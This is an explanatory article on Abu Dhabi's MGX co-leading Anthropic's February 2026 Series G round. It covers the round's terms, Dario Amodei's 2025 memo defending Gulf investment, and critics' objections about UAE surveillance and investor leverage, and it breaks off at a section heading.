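# MGX's investment in Anthropic's 2026 Series G round and the dispute over Gulf state money

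## The February 2026 round and MGX's place in it

Anthropic is the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, started it in 2021 with other former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It is a public benefit corporation, which means it must balance its shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock-market listing, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

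On 12 February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. One of the more prominent investors was MGX, an AI investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, the capital emirate of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic had at first ruled out money from the Gulf on national security and moral grounds. It changed course in 2025, when Amodei told staff in a memo that the company would seek Gulf investment.

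### MGX

A UAE government council on AI announced the creation of MGX on 11 March 2024, seven weeks after the country's president set up the council, according to the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). MGX's founding partners were Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs the board. The National (2024) reported that the first chief executive was Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, who ran Mubadala's direct investments, and that Mubadala's chief executive became vice chairman.

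MGX's starting capital would also come from Abu Dhabi's government, according to unnamed people cited by The Edge Malaysia. They said that MGX would use this new money to make its own deals, while Mubadala and G42 would keep their existing portfolios. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, reported that by June 2026 MGX had raised an AI fund of close to $50 billion, relying on outside investors for the first time. MGX aims to manage more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026).

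Before it bought into Anthropic, MGX owned stakes in two of Anthropic's direct rivals, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Its major investment in OpenAI came in a 2025 round that valued the company at $300 billion. Combs (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding*, listed other holdings and plans: a part in the roughly $40 billion purchase of Aligned Data Centers, a stake in the joint venture that kept TikTok running in America, and a plan to build a very large AI campus in Europe with the chipmaker Nvidia and French companies. EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter, described holding stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic as a great advantage at a time when many people treat backing one developer as taking sides. The portfolio is consistent both with an investor that wants exposure to the whole industry without favouring any developer and with a state that wants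 close ties to every leading one.

### The terms

A private company usually raises money in funding rounds, in which it creates new shares and sells them to a group of investors at a negotiated price. The larger rounds carry letters by custom, so Anthropic's Series G followed its Series F. The post-money valuation is the price of a new share multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. The pre-money valuation is that figure minus the cash raised, and it represents what the investors thought the company was worth without their money. Anthropic's Series G valuation was $350 billion pre-money and $380 billion post-money.

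Anthropic (2026) named GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, and Coatue, an American investment firm, as the round's leads. The five co-leads were D. E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer, Founders Fund, ICONIQ and MGX. Anthropic also listed thirty "significant investors", including the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), so MGX was not the only Gulf state investor in the round. State money was not unusual in the round, since GIC was a lead and Temasek, another Singaporean state investor, was further down the list. Anthropic said it would spend the proceeds on research, products and computing infrastructure.

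Anthropic said the $30 billion included "a portion" of investments that Microsoft and Nvidia had already announced, but not how large that portion was. The two companies had promised $15 billion in November 2025, in a deal that would eventually commit Anthropic to buying about $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft (O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic's $380 billion valuation vaults it next to OpenAI, SpaceX*). If the portion was less than the full $15 billion, as the word implies, the other investors supplied more than half of the round.

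Anthropic's valuation had slightly more than doubled in five months. Its Series F, which closed in September 2025 with QIA already among the investors, raised $13 billion at a post-money valuation of $183 billion (Anthropic 2025). The share price rose less, from $140.97 to $259.14, or 84%, according to Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a data page from a marketplace for private companies' shares. The valuation grew faster because the number of shares also increased. Anthropic was not yet profitable. It put its run-rate revenue, meaning its current sales projected over a full year, at $14 billion, so investors were paying about 27 times sales.

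Forge also lists the rights attached to the shares, which look ordinary. If Anthropic is sold or wound up, a Series G holder may either take back what it paid or convert to common stock and take its proportional share. Each share converts into one common share. The 6% dividend does not accumulate, so Anthropic doesn't owe holders for years when it pays none. Forge shows the same terms for Anthropic's earlier rounds. Nothing in the data indicates that the Series G came with special conditions, but the data are broken down by class of share, not by investor, so they don't rule out a private arrangement with one buyer.

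### How the round grew

Anthropic first sought about $10 billion and then doubled its target, according to MENA TECH's *UAE's MGX in talks to join Anthropic's $20 billion funding round*. By 10 February, Bloomberg's sources put the round at more than $20 billion. Two days later, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion.

Waya Media's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20bn Funding Round* put the valuation at approximately $350 billion shortly before Anthropic announced $380 billion. The difference equals the $30 billion raised, so the earlier figure was probably a pre-money valuation, and the price probably held steady while Anthropic sold more stock. Part of the increase in the round's size may also come from a difference in counting, if the earlier reports left out the Microsoft and Nvidia money that Anthropic included in its total.

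Anthropic had more willing investors than it had planned for, so it may have had less need of any single one, including MGX. However, a company can also raise its target because a few large investors have already agreed to invest.

### How much MGX put in

Anthropic confirmed that MGX was a co-lead but did not say how much it or any other investor paid. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) repeated the list of leads and co-leads on the day of the announcement. MENA TECH wrote afterwards that MGX's contribution was not yet known, and no disclosure of the sum has come to light since.

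Two days before the announcement, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) cited anonymous people familiar with the matter who said MGX was in talks to provide "hundreds of millions of dollars", though nobody had made a final decision. The sources were right that MGX would join and that an announcement was days away, which lends some credibility to the rest of their account. But they described a round of a little over $20 billion, and the final round was about 50% larger, so MGX's contribution could have grown too. Most later articles that give "hundreds of millions" trace back to this report, so they add no independent support.

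Anthropic sold about 7.9% of itself in the round ($30 billion divided by $380 billion). If MGX paid $500 million, a figure chosen only because it is in the middle of "hundreds of millions", it provided 1.7% of the money raised and bought 0.13% of the company. At the main price on Forge's page, that is about 1.9 million shares out of nearly 1.5 billion.

| If MGX paid | Share of the $30 billion | Share of Anthropic |
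|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| $500 million | 1.7% | 0.13% |
| $900 million | 3.0% | 0.24% |
| $3.8 billion | 12.7% | 1.0% |

The last row is for scale. To own even one percent of Anthropic through this round, MGX would have had to pay several times the upper limit of "hundreds of millions".

Counting shares rather than dollars, the buyers together received closer to 8.7% of the company than 7.9%, because some shares sold for less than the main price. Forge lists about 15 million of the roughly 128 million new shares at lower prices, most of them at $20.93. That price also appears in several of Anthropic's other rounds, which suggests that older commitments were converting into shares on terms fixed long before, though Forge gives no explanation. Excluding the Microsoft and Nvidia money, $500 million is a larger part of what remains, but still no more than 3.3%.

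These figures cover only what MGX bought in February 2026. Bloomberg described the deal as "adding to its commitment" to Anthropic, which could mean that MGX already held some stock, but EnterpriseAM called QIA the only known Middle Eastern backer before this round. MGX's total holding did become much larger at some point. *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Arab News, 2026) equated the price at Anthropic's November 2026 listing with a value of $1.5 trillion. At that value, a $500 million stake from the Series G would have been worth at most about $2 billion, but Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, put MGX's gain at $20 billion. So either MGX paid far more in February than Bloomberg's sources expected, or it bought a lot of stock at other times.

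### What a co-lead is

The lead investor in a round normally negotiates the price and terms with the company, examines its books more closely than the other investors do, and invests one of the largest amounts. The other investors mostly accept those terms. GIC and Coatue led the Series G. GIC (2026) described itself as a co-lead, and the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) announced that it had advised GIC "as lead investor".

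"Co-lead" is a vaguer term than "lead." It can mean that several firms shared the negotiating, or it can be a courtesy to an investor that committed early, invested a lot, or has a name the company wants near the top of the press release. A courtesy title is more likely here, because Anthropic listed co-leads separately from leads and seven firms are unlikely to have bargained over one share price.

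MGX's title of co-lead may be evidence of a large investment, and the average contribution gives a weak reason to suspect that its final amount was towards the top of the reported range or above it. Anthropic named 39 investors, counting Microsoft and Nvidia, so the $30 billion round averaged about $770 million per investor. A co-lead that paid $500 million would have paid less than that average, which would be a little odd. The evidence is weak because a few very large contributions probably pull the average up, and a typical investor may have paid much less.

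The titles also changed from round to round. The table uses Anthropic's announcements of the Series F and Series G, and GIC's (2026) notice of the May 2026 Series H.

| Investor | Series F (September 2025) | Series G (February 2026) | Series H (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIC | significant investor | lead | co-lead |
| Coatue | significant investor | lead | co-lead |
| ICONIQ | lead | co-lead | co-lead |
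| Fidelity | co-lead | significant investor | significant investor |
| Lightspeed | co-lead | significant investor | significant investor |
| MGX | not named | co-lead | significant investor |

MGX had a lower-ranking investor title in May, even though Semafor reported that it was adding to its stake. The title evidently describes an investor's role in one transaction and is a poor guide to how much of the company the investor owns.

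MGX's description in the press release is also a poor guide to control, because a stake of a fraction of one percent carries almost no weight in a shareholder vote. Any real leverage MGX gained in February would have come from other terms, such as a board seat, a right to see confidential information, a veto over certain decisions, or a promise about where Anthropic would build data centres. Anthropic's announcement mentioned no such terms for MGX or any other investor. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because companies seldom put such rights in press releases and private investment contracts usually stay private.

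## The case for taking Gulf money: Amodei's 2025 memo

### The 2024 refusal and the FTX shares

Anthropic's early refusal of Gulf money was narrower than later accounts suggest. The best-documented episode dates from March 2024 and involved shares owned by FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had paid $500 million for about 8% of Anthropic in 2021. FTX had since gone bankrupt, and its bankruptcy estate was selling the shares to repay FTX's customers. None of the proceeds went to Anthropic.

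Several sovereign wealth funds were interested in buying FTX's stake in Anthropic. PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors*, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money because of national security concerns. Dario Amodei and his sister and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, took no part in the sale talks but had the right to challenge a buyer. They told the bankers they would not object to other sovereign funds, including Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi fund that had helped found MGX earlier that month.

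ATIC Third International Investment Company, a firm linked to Mubadala, became the largest buyer of FTX's Anthropic shares. According to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*, court documents showed ATIC paying nearly $500 million of the $884 million total. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* reported that ATIC bought 16.6 million of the 29.5 million shares on sale, five times as many as the trading firm Jane Street. ATIC's purchase was about 3% of Anthropic at the time, more than ten times the share that MGX could have bought with "hundreds of millions of dollars" in the Series G.

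The purchase might also explain most of the $20 billion gain MGX reportedly made on Anthropic. If ATIC kept its shares and no split changed their number, it held about 1.1% of the company after the Series G. That stake would be worth at most about $17 billion at the $1.5 trillion listing value. But this explanation holds only if Mubadala passed the shares to MGX or the estimate combined the two investors' holdings, and there is no direct evidence of either.

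Abu Dhabi money was therefore acceptable to Anthropic in 2024, at least from a buyer of existing shares. PYMNTS and The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* both give national security as the reason for excluding Saudi Arabia, but neither explains why the UAE was treated differently. Excluding Saudi Arabia also cost Anthropic nothing, since the estate was receiving the money and had other buyers. In 2025, Anthropic began asking Gulf states for money for itself.

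### The argument of the memo

Amodei sent the memo to Anthropic's staff over Slack in July 2025. WIRED obtained it, and other outlets reported its main passages. He wrote that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar even though this would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

Amodei estimated the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more" and wrote that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier", meaning among the few companies with the most capable models. Anthropic's previous round, in March 2025, had raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion, according to The American Bazaar. Anthropic could never have raised all of the Middle Eastern capital, but even 5% of Amodei's estimate would have been more than the March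 round.

The argument also assumes that Anthropic should be on the frontier. Amodei was writing to employees, most of whom presumably already believed that a developer that takes the dangers of AI seriously can do more about them if it has one of the best models. It can study the most advanced systems directly, and governments and competitors have more reason to listen to it. Someone who doubts that Anthropic is safer than its rivals, or thinks its presence mainly speeds up the race, has little reason to accept the rest of the memo, except as a business case.

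Anthropic's rivals were already taking Gulf money. Kurko (2025) noted in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* that a UAE state-owned investment group was backing OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia had accompanied President Trump to the Middle East in May 2025, but Anthropic did not join the trip. Amodei called this a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained by getting "deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East". He wrote that Anthropic had failed to prevent it collectively and was now "stuck with it as an individual company".

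Refusing Gulf money is a collective action problem. If every leading American developer refused it, the Gulf states would have no stake in frontier AI and less bargaining power. If only Anthropic refuses, the money goes to its competitors, the Gulf states get their stake anyway, and Anthropic is weaker. Anthropic can therefore consistently want a rule that binds everyone while declining to follow it alone, much as a company can lobby for a carbon tax without volunteering to pay one. But every AI developer can use the same reasoning, and each one that takes the money gives the others another reason to take it.

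Amodei called enriching dictators "a real downside" and said he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He was right, because a company cannot trace everyone who profits from its shares, let alone its products. Abu Dhabi was also already in a position to benefit. ATIC had paid about $30 a share in 2024, and investors in Anthropic's September 2025 round paid $140.97.

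The harm is also smaller than a Gulf fund's whole profit on Anthropic shares, because a fund that cannot buy them will invest in something else. Anthropic enriches the fund only by the difference between the two returns. That difference could be small or even negative if the fund would otherwise invest in a similar rival, and very large if it would otherwise buy government bonds.

Still, Amodei was arguing against the most extreme version of the objection, the rule that no bad person may ever benefit. A company can reject that rule and still refuse to sell shares to a government that jails its critics, or limit how much such governments may own. To justify taking the money, Amodei needed to show that this particular sale was acceptable, so he distinguished selling shares from supplying hardware.

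### Shares and hardware

Amodei proposed seeking a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment from Gulf countries". By this he meant that the investors would get shares and any profit from them, but no leverage over Anthropic. He did not want to build data centres in the region. He thought it "dangerous" to hand authoritarian governments key AI hardware, according to Tangermann's *So Much for Ethical AI*. His reason, quoted in The American Bazaar, was that such governments could use AI "to gain military dominance or to gain leverage over democratic countries".

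A government gains more control over AI by hosting a training cluster than by buying a small stake in an AI company. A training cluster is a large group of AI chips in one place, used to train a model. The host government can tax it, cut off its power, search it or seize it, regardless of the contract. If the cluster holds a trained model, the government may be able to copy that too. A small shareholder has a claim on part of the company's value and perhaps a few votes, but it cannot use its shares to obtain chips or a copy of Claude without the company's cooperation.

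Anthropic had been making a similar case in public. In January 2025 the US government published a rule limiting worldwide exports of advanced AI chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) recommended keeping and strengthening the chip controls. In March 2025 the company had also asked for controls on the H20, an Nvidia chip then on sale to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). The H20 was weaker than Nvidia's best chips for initial training, but Anthropic said it was excellent at generating text, which is a large part of how developers now train models to reason.

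Anthropic's public position on data centres abroad was softer than the memo. Anthropic asked that countries sign agreements with the United States to prevent chip smuggling before they could host certain data centres. That would allow large clusters in the Gulf if its governments accepted the terms. In both the memo and its public position, however, Anthropic treated control of chips as the main danger, and selling shares to Qatar contradicts neither.

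Past Gulf investment gives some support to the view that owning shares in a company is not an easy way to acquire its technology. After the 2008 financial crisis, Gulf sovereign wealth funds supplied a lot of Silicon Valley's money, but Powers (2026), in *Nvidia in the Gulf*, found that their stakes brought little technology or productive capacity home. Gulf companies remained far from the technological frontier.

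That record may be a poor guide to how MGX will behave. Powers thinks the Gulf states seem to be changing their approach, and G42, one of MGX's founding partners, works on data centres in the UAE. An investor that is trying to build its own AI industry has more reason to ask for something besides a financial return.

If Anthropic's shares rise, a Gulf state can also sell them and spend the profit on chips. This was not a strong objection in July 2025, because the UAE was already rich and American export rules limited its chip purchases more than its budget did. The objection became stronger in July 2026, when the US Department of Commerce lifted its restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to the UAE. This gave the UAE government and G42 "near-unfettered access", according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. The UAE can now turn extra money into computing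 power more easily, but it is already so rich that any one investment adds little.

The rule change also meant that Anthropic could do little to limit the UAE's supply of chips by refusing to build data centres there, since other companies could now supply the same chips. Refusing would still keep Anthropic's models off Emirati soil.

### What Amodei conceded

Amodei himself raised a more serious problem for the distinction, which is that an investor holding only shares can still have influence if the company expects to need more of its money. He wrote that "the implicit promise of investing in future rounds" could give Gulf investors "some soft power" and make the concessions he wanted to avoid "a bit harder to resist" in future. He also worried that Anthropic might be unable to raise the largest sums without agreeing to some of those concessions.

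Suppose a Gulf fund buys Anthropic shares with no conditions attached. A year later, when Anthropic is raising money again, the fund mentions that it would like a data centre in its country. It has no contractual right to one and makes no threat, but Anthropic knows that if it refuses, the fund may invest less. The fund therefore has leverage even though its first investment was purely financial on paper. How much leverage it has depends on how easily Anthropic could replace the money.

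Amodei's answer was to "see how much we can get without agreeing to these things" and then to "hold firm if they ask". That is a sensible way to negotiate, but it is only a statement of intent. The passages the press reported mention no cap on Gulf ownership and no outside body that would have to approve a concession. The plan also gets harder to follow as Anthropic raises more money from the Gulf, because it has more to lose by refusing the next request.

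Amodei predicted a "comms headache" and described the media as "always looking for hypocrisy, while also being very stupid". Tangermann later wrote that Anthropic had given in to temptation. Much of the coverage contrasted the memo with Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he wrote that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because selling a small stake to Qatar does not let Qatar set those terms, provided that the stake really comes without leverage.

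The 2024 refusal is harder to reconcile with the memo. Saudi Arabia would only have been buying shares from a bankrupt company's estate, not getting chips or a data centre. Anthropic would have received no new money, so there was no promise of future rounds to worry about, yet it still ruled Saudi Arabia out on national security grounds. If a passive shareholding was a security problem then, it is not obvious why one would be harmless in 2025. Anthropic could reply that it judges countries separately, since it had accepted Mubadala in 2024 and the memo named only the UAE and Qatar. But then its case rests partly on a judgement about which Gulf governments are tolerable, which does not follow from the distinction between shares and hardware.

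Amodei had fewer doubts about selling Claude in the region. He called this a "pure positive" as long as Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its acceptable use policy. He expected it to benefit health and economic development. But governments can also be customers, so how beneficial the sales are depends on how well Anthropic can detect misuse by a state.

### From the memo to MGX

Talks with Gulf investors became public within days of the leak. On 28 July 2025, *Anthropic in talks to raise funding at $150 billion valuation* (Sultanli, 2025) cited the Financial Times in naming MGX among the investors discussing a round of $3 billion to $5 billion. Two days later the expected valuation was $170 billion, and The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025) listed Amazon and a UAE sovereign fund among the other potential backers. By mid-August Anthropic had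 also been talking to QIA, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nears Funding at $170 Billion Valuation* (2025).

The round became the Series F and raised $13 billion, more than two and a half times the top of the range reported in July. Anthropic named QIA among 19 "significant investors" but did not name MGX. MGX's talks may have failed over price or terms, or may have needed more time, or MGX may have bought a stake too small for Anthropic to mention.

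Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source that Anthropic had "previously ignored". That is fair for the company's own fundraising, but ATIC's purchase shows that it was not true of Anthropic's shareholders. QIA (2025) confirmed its investment without giving an amount or mentioning conditions. QIA (2026) later announced that it had also invested in the next two rounds. Amodei had this kind of repeat investment in mind when he warned about soft power, although a satisfied investor with no further demands would also invest again.

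In October 2025, about a month after the Series F closed, Amodei toured the Middle East and met representatives of MGX to discuss more funding. One person told Bloomberg that MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, attended the meeting, and another stressed that the talks were preliminary (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic CEO Held Funding Talks With MGX During Mideast Tour*, 2025). MGX co-led the Series G four months later.

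*Anthropic in funding talks with Abu Dhabi’s MGX, others in Middle East* (2025), an AI-assisted Investing.com summary of Bloomberg's reporting, said that Amodei and other executives also met political and business leaders in Qatar, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia during the trip. It also said that, besides funding, Anthropic was seeking computing capacity in the Middle East for its products, and that Amodei had met officials from G42.

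Capacity "for its AI products" probably means chips for running Claude for customers, not for training new models. Renting such chips from a local company would arguably respect Amodei's condition that Anthropic not build data centres in the region. But a data centre that runs Claude normally has to store Claude's weights, which would give the local government some of the opportunities to seize or copy the model that make a training cluster dangerous. The talks also meant Anthropic was seeking money from MGX while discussing computing with one of its founding partners, which would make it harder to keep the investment purely financial.

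## The case against taking it

Critics object mainly that taking Gulf money contradicts Anthropic's own statements about authoritarian governments, that MGX's chairman is too closely connected to state surveillance, and that Anthropic will find it hard to refuse an investor whose money it wants again. Most of the public criticism has come from journalists.

### Anthropic's statements about authoritarianism

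The first critics responded within days of the memo's leak in July 2025. Tangermann called it a "major reversal" and pointed out that Anthropic bases its constitution for Claude, the document setting out how the model should behave, partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Kurko was more sympathetic and described the company's dilemma as "troubling, but potentially unavoidable". An Anthropic spokesperson told Benzinga that the company believed in "sharing the benefits of AI" and served the Middle East commercially under its usage policy. This defends selling Claude in the Gulf but doesn't address the critics' main complaint, which was about selling shares to Gulf governments.

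The constitution is weak evidence of hypocrisy, because it governs Claude's behaviour, not Anthropic's choice of shareholders. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is stronger evidence. He warned that AI would probably improve propaganda and surveillance, and he wanted democracies to set the terms for AI partly to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. That concern applies to any repressive government, however small the country.

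Amodei also proposed an "entente strategy" in the essay, in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly and keep key hardware from its adversaries. It would then offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in exchange for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. Abu Dhabi received a share of the benefits as stock, and there is no sign that it promised anything about democracy in return. This conflicts with the essay more clearly than the point critics usually cite, although Amodei could answer that scaling up quickly is expensive and that Gulf investors were paying for part of it.

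Sam Biddle made the most detailed case that Anthropic was inconsistent in The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, published in June 2026. He compared the company's investors with its policy paper *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, in which it wrote that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". The paper does not mention MGX's stake. Two weeks after publishing it, Anthropic announced a $65 billion round, the Series H, in which MGX invested again. Biddle conceded that MGX had bought in late, so its stake was probably small and its influence limited, but he concluded that Anthropic had a double standard and was as "ethically flexible" as its competitors. Anthropic declined to comment and MGX did not respond.

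Whether the policy paper conflicts with the investment depends on which governments Anthropic was condemning, and it was mostly condemning China's. The company said it focused on the Chinese Communist Party because it was the regime "most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism", and that China was the only country besides the United States with well-resourced labs pursuing the frontier. Anthropic recommended closing the gaps in chip controls, stopping Chinese labs from copying American models, and promoting exports of American AI, but made no recommendation about who may own an American developer.

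However, Anthropic stated the underlying principle much more broadly. It wrote that elected governments should be responsible for AI's rules, and that it was concerned about "any powerful authoritarian political systems with access to frontier AI systems". The UAE is certainly authoritarian, but it is less clearly "powerful" in the sense Anthropic meant, and a small shareholding does not in itself give it access to anything a paying customer lacks.

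So the investment does not strictly contradict the paper, but it is in tension with the paper's reasons. Much of Anthropic's case against the Chinese government was moral: the government censors speech, represses dissidents, and uses facial recognition and biometric data to control the people of Xinjiang. If those are reasons to keep a government away from the frontier of AI, they are also reasons to hesitate before making a similar government a part-owner. Anthropic also listed a "colossal capital advantage from revenues and financing" among America's strengths, and some of that financing came from Abu Dhabi and Qatar. Anthropic could reasonably argue that authoritarian money is helping a democracy to win, but it did not make that argument in the paper.

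Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the UAE resembled China in its heavy use of AI surveillance, and that Anthropic's arguments therefore looked more like "a cynical policy position" than sincere opposition to authoritarian governments. He thought the motive was to avoid regulation, since Washington is likely to regulate a company lightly if it sees the company's success as a matter of national security. Tokson was questioning Anthropic's sincerity rather than its policy, as he generally supports restricting chip exports to China.

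There is little evidence for that motive. Anthropic argued in the paper that a close race with China could make governments reluctant to adopt policies that encourage responsible AI development, a concern it would be unlikely to raise if it wanted to escape such policies. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic fears a Chinese lead, worries much less about the UAE, and wanted the money. Even if Tokson is right that Anthropic was insincere, whether the investment is harmful depends on who the investor is and what it can do with its position.

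### The UAE's record and ToTok

The UAE is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies. Biddle wrote that it has no political parties, free press, open elections or freedom of assembly, and that people whose speech causes "damage to national unity" risk life imprisonment or the death penalty. He cited the US State Department's 2024 human rights report, which described credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention and serious restrictions on the media. The UAE is an American ally, so the department had little reason to exaggerate. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, gives the country 18 out of 100. Amodei, who used the word "dictators" himself, did not dispute the general picture.

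The best-known surveillance allegation against the UAE concerns ToTok, a messaging app unrelated to TikTok. The UAE blocks internet calls on Skype, WhatsApp and similar services, but its regulators approved ToTok, and millions of people downloaded it. Mazzetti, Perlroth and Bergman (2019) reported in The New York Times that December that the app was secretly a spying tool. According to the passage quoted in DW's *ToTok app 'spying tool' for UAE* (2019), the UAE's government used it to track "every conversation, movement, relationship, appointment, sound and image" of its users. Fortune (2019) reported that the newspaper relied on American officials familiar with a classified intelligence assessment and on its own investigation. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores.

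Company filings confirm that G42, later one of MGX's founding partners, had a stake in the app. The Associated Press' *Co-creator defends suspected UAE spying app called ToTok* reported that G42 was ToTok's only registered shareholder, though the app's co-creator, Giacomo Ziani, said there was another large investor he would not name. Bill Marczak, a computer scientist who studies Emirati spying, identified the directors listed in the filings. He found that G42's sole director was the public relations manager of Sheikh Tahnoon's office. The sole director of Breej Holding, the app's publisher, was Tahnoon's adopted son, and the sole director of a third firm, ToTok Technology, was an executive at Tahnoon's company Royal Group.

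ToTok's and Breej's records disappeared from Abu Dhabi's public database after the suspicions emerged and reappeared after an AP journalist asked about them. The registry blamed a "data migration" problem.

G42's shareholding is therefore documented, and the connection to Tahnoon rests on filings and on Marczak's identification of the people in them. The claim that the government monitored users' messages is still an allegation. The American officials support it, as does an engineer who worked at G42 at the time. The Intercept recounted that the engineer told WIRED that AI analysed all of ToTok's voice, video and text chats for anything the government found suspicious. Both sources are anonymous, but they seem to be independent of each other, which makes the allegation fairly credible. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Surveillance of individuals in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and globally*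 (2019) lists the UAE as the "suspected state sponsor", but that entry dates from the same month as the Times article and may rely on it.

Technical analysis did not settle whether ToTok was used for spying. Patrick Wardle, a former US National Security Agency hacker, examined the app and found that it "simply does what it claims to do". Ziani quoted this in the app's defence but left out the next sentence, in which Wardle said this could be the genius of a mass surveillance operation. Users willingly gave ToTok access to their microphones, photos and locations. If the government could get that information from the operator, it would not need hidden spyware.

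The UAE government denied using ToTok for mass surveillance (Paganini, 2019, *UAE government denies using ToTok for mass surveillance*). Emirati authorities also said they prohibit "unlawful interception", which does not rule out interception that Emirati law allows. Ziani denied that the company collected conversation data and said he knew of no ties to the intelligence services. G42 denied any connection to DarkMatter, an Emirati security firm that had hired former American spies, although G42's chief executive had run a DarkMatter subsidiary for years.

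The ToTok affair took place more than four years before MGX existed, but the two are connected through Tahnoon, who chairs both MGX and G42. Biddle also cited a 2020 investigation in which Marczak placed Tahnoon at the centre of many hacking and surveillance operations. G42 declined to comment to Biddle, and neither it nor MGX responded to his requests to interview Tahnoon.

Tahnoon might be able to use Claude to spy on people, which he cannot do with Anthropic shares. Biddle found some evidence that his companies use Claude. Internet address records show that both G42 and MGX have configured their systems to let staff use Anthropic's tools. The records do not show what staff use the tools for, since summarising company accounts would require the same setup as searching intercepted messages. G42 could also be a customer whether or not MGX was a shareholder. The surveillance record is therefore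 a stronger argument against selling Claude to G42 than against selling stock to MGX, unless having MGX as a shareholder makes Anthropic less willing to enforce its usage policy against G42.

### Dependence on future rounds

Amodei himself warned in the memo that the hope of future investment could give Gulf states "soft power". Kurko doubted that Amodei could keep to his conditions without falling behind competitors that had none.

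Anthropic's managers could guess what would annoy a large investor and avoid it without anyone in Abu Dhabi asking them to. They might, for example, leave Emirati surveillance out of a policy paper or be slow to suspend a G42 account. This kind of influence leaves no contract or email behind, so it is hard to prove or disprove.

Anthropic's policy paper offers limited evidence that the money did not change what the company was willing to say. Anthropic complained that Chinese firms were using American chips in foreign data centres, but gave Southeast Asia as its example and did not mention the Gulf. That omission could be tact towards an investor, though Amodei's 2024 essay did not single out the Gulf when discussing authoritarianism either, and Anthropic was not yet raising money there. Anthropic also asked the US government to stop Chinese labs from using chips in foreign data centres,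 which could cost data centres in the UAE some business.

MGX also backs OpenAI and xAI, so any money Anthropic turns down might go to a rival. But MGX needs good investments too, and it has only a few frontier developers to choose from. The gain that Varghese reported suggests that staying out of Anthropic would have cost MGX a lot of money.

Tahnoon's other investments give critics some reason to suspect that he uses money to gain political favours. Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee pointed to reports that he had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, shortly before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* described an investigation involving a $500 million crypto deal and American approval of half a million advanced AI chips for the UAE. The timing does not prove that the deal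 secured the approval, and a stake of nearly half in a president's family business is not closely comparable to a small stake in Anthropic. The Senate staff were not writing about Anthropic, and members of Congress appear to have shown far more interest in Tahnoon's dealings with the Trumps than in MGX's investment.

Anthropic has not publicly answered the worry about dependence in detail. The nearest it has come is Amodei's plan, written for his staff, to "hold firm" if Gulf investors ask for concessions. Outsiders have no good way to check whether anyone has asked.

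## Where the two sides part: influence, need and who gains

Parts of this dispute became easier to check when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq, because a company that lists in the United States must publish its voting rules, finances and most important contracts. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

### Can MGX influence Anthropic?

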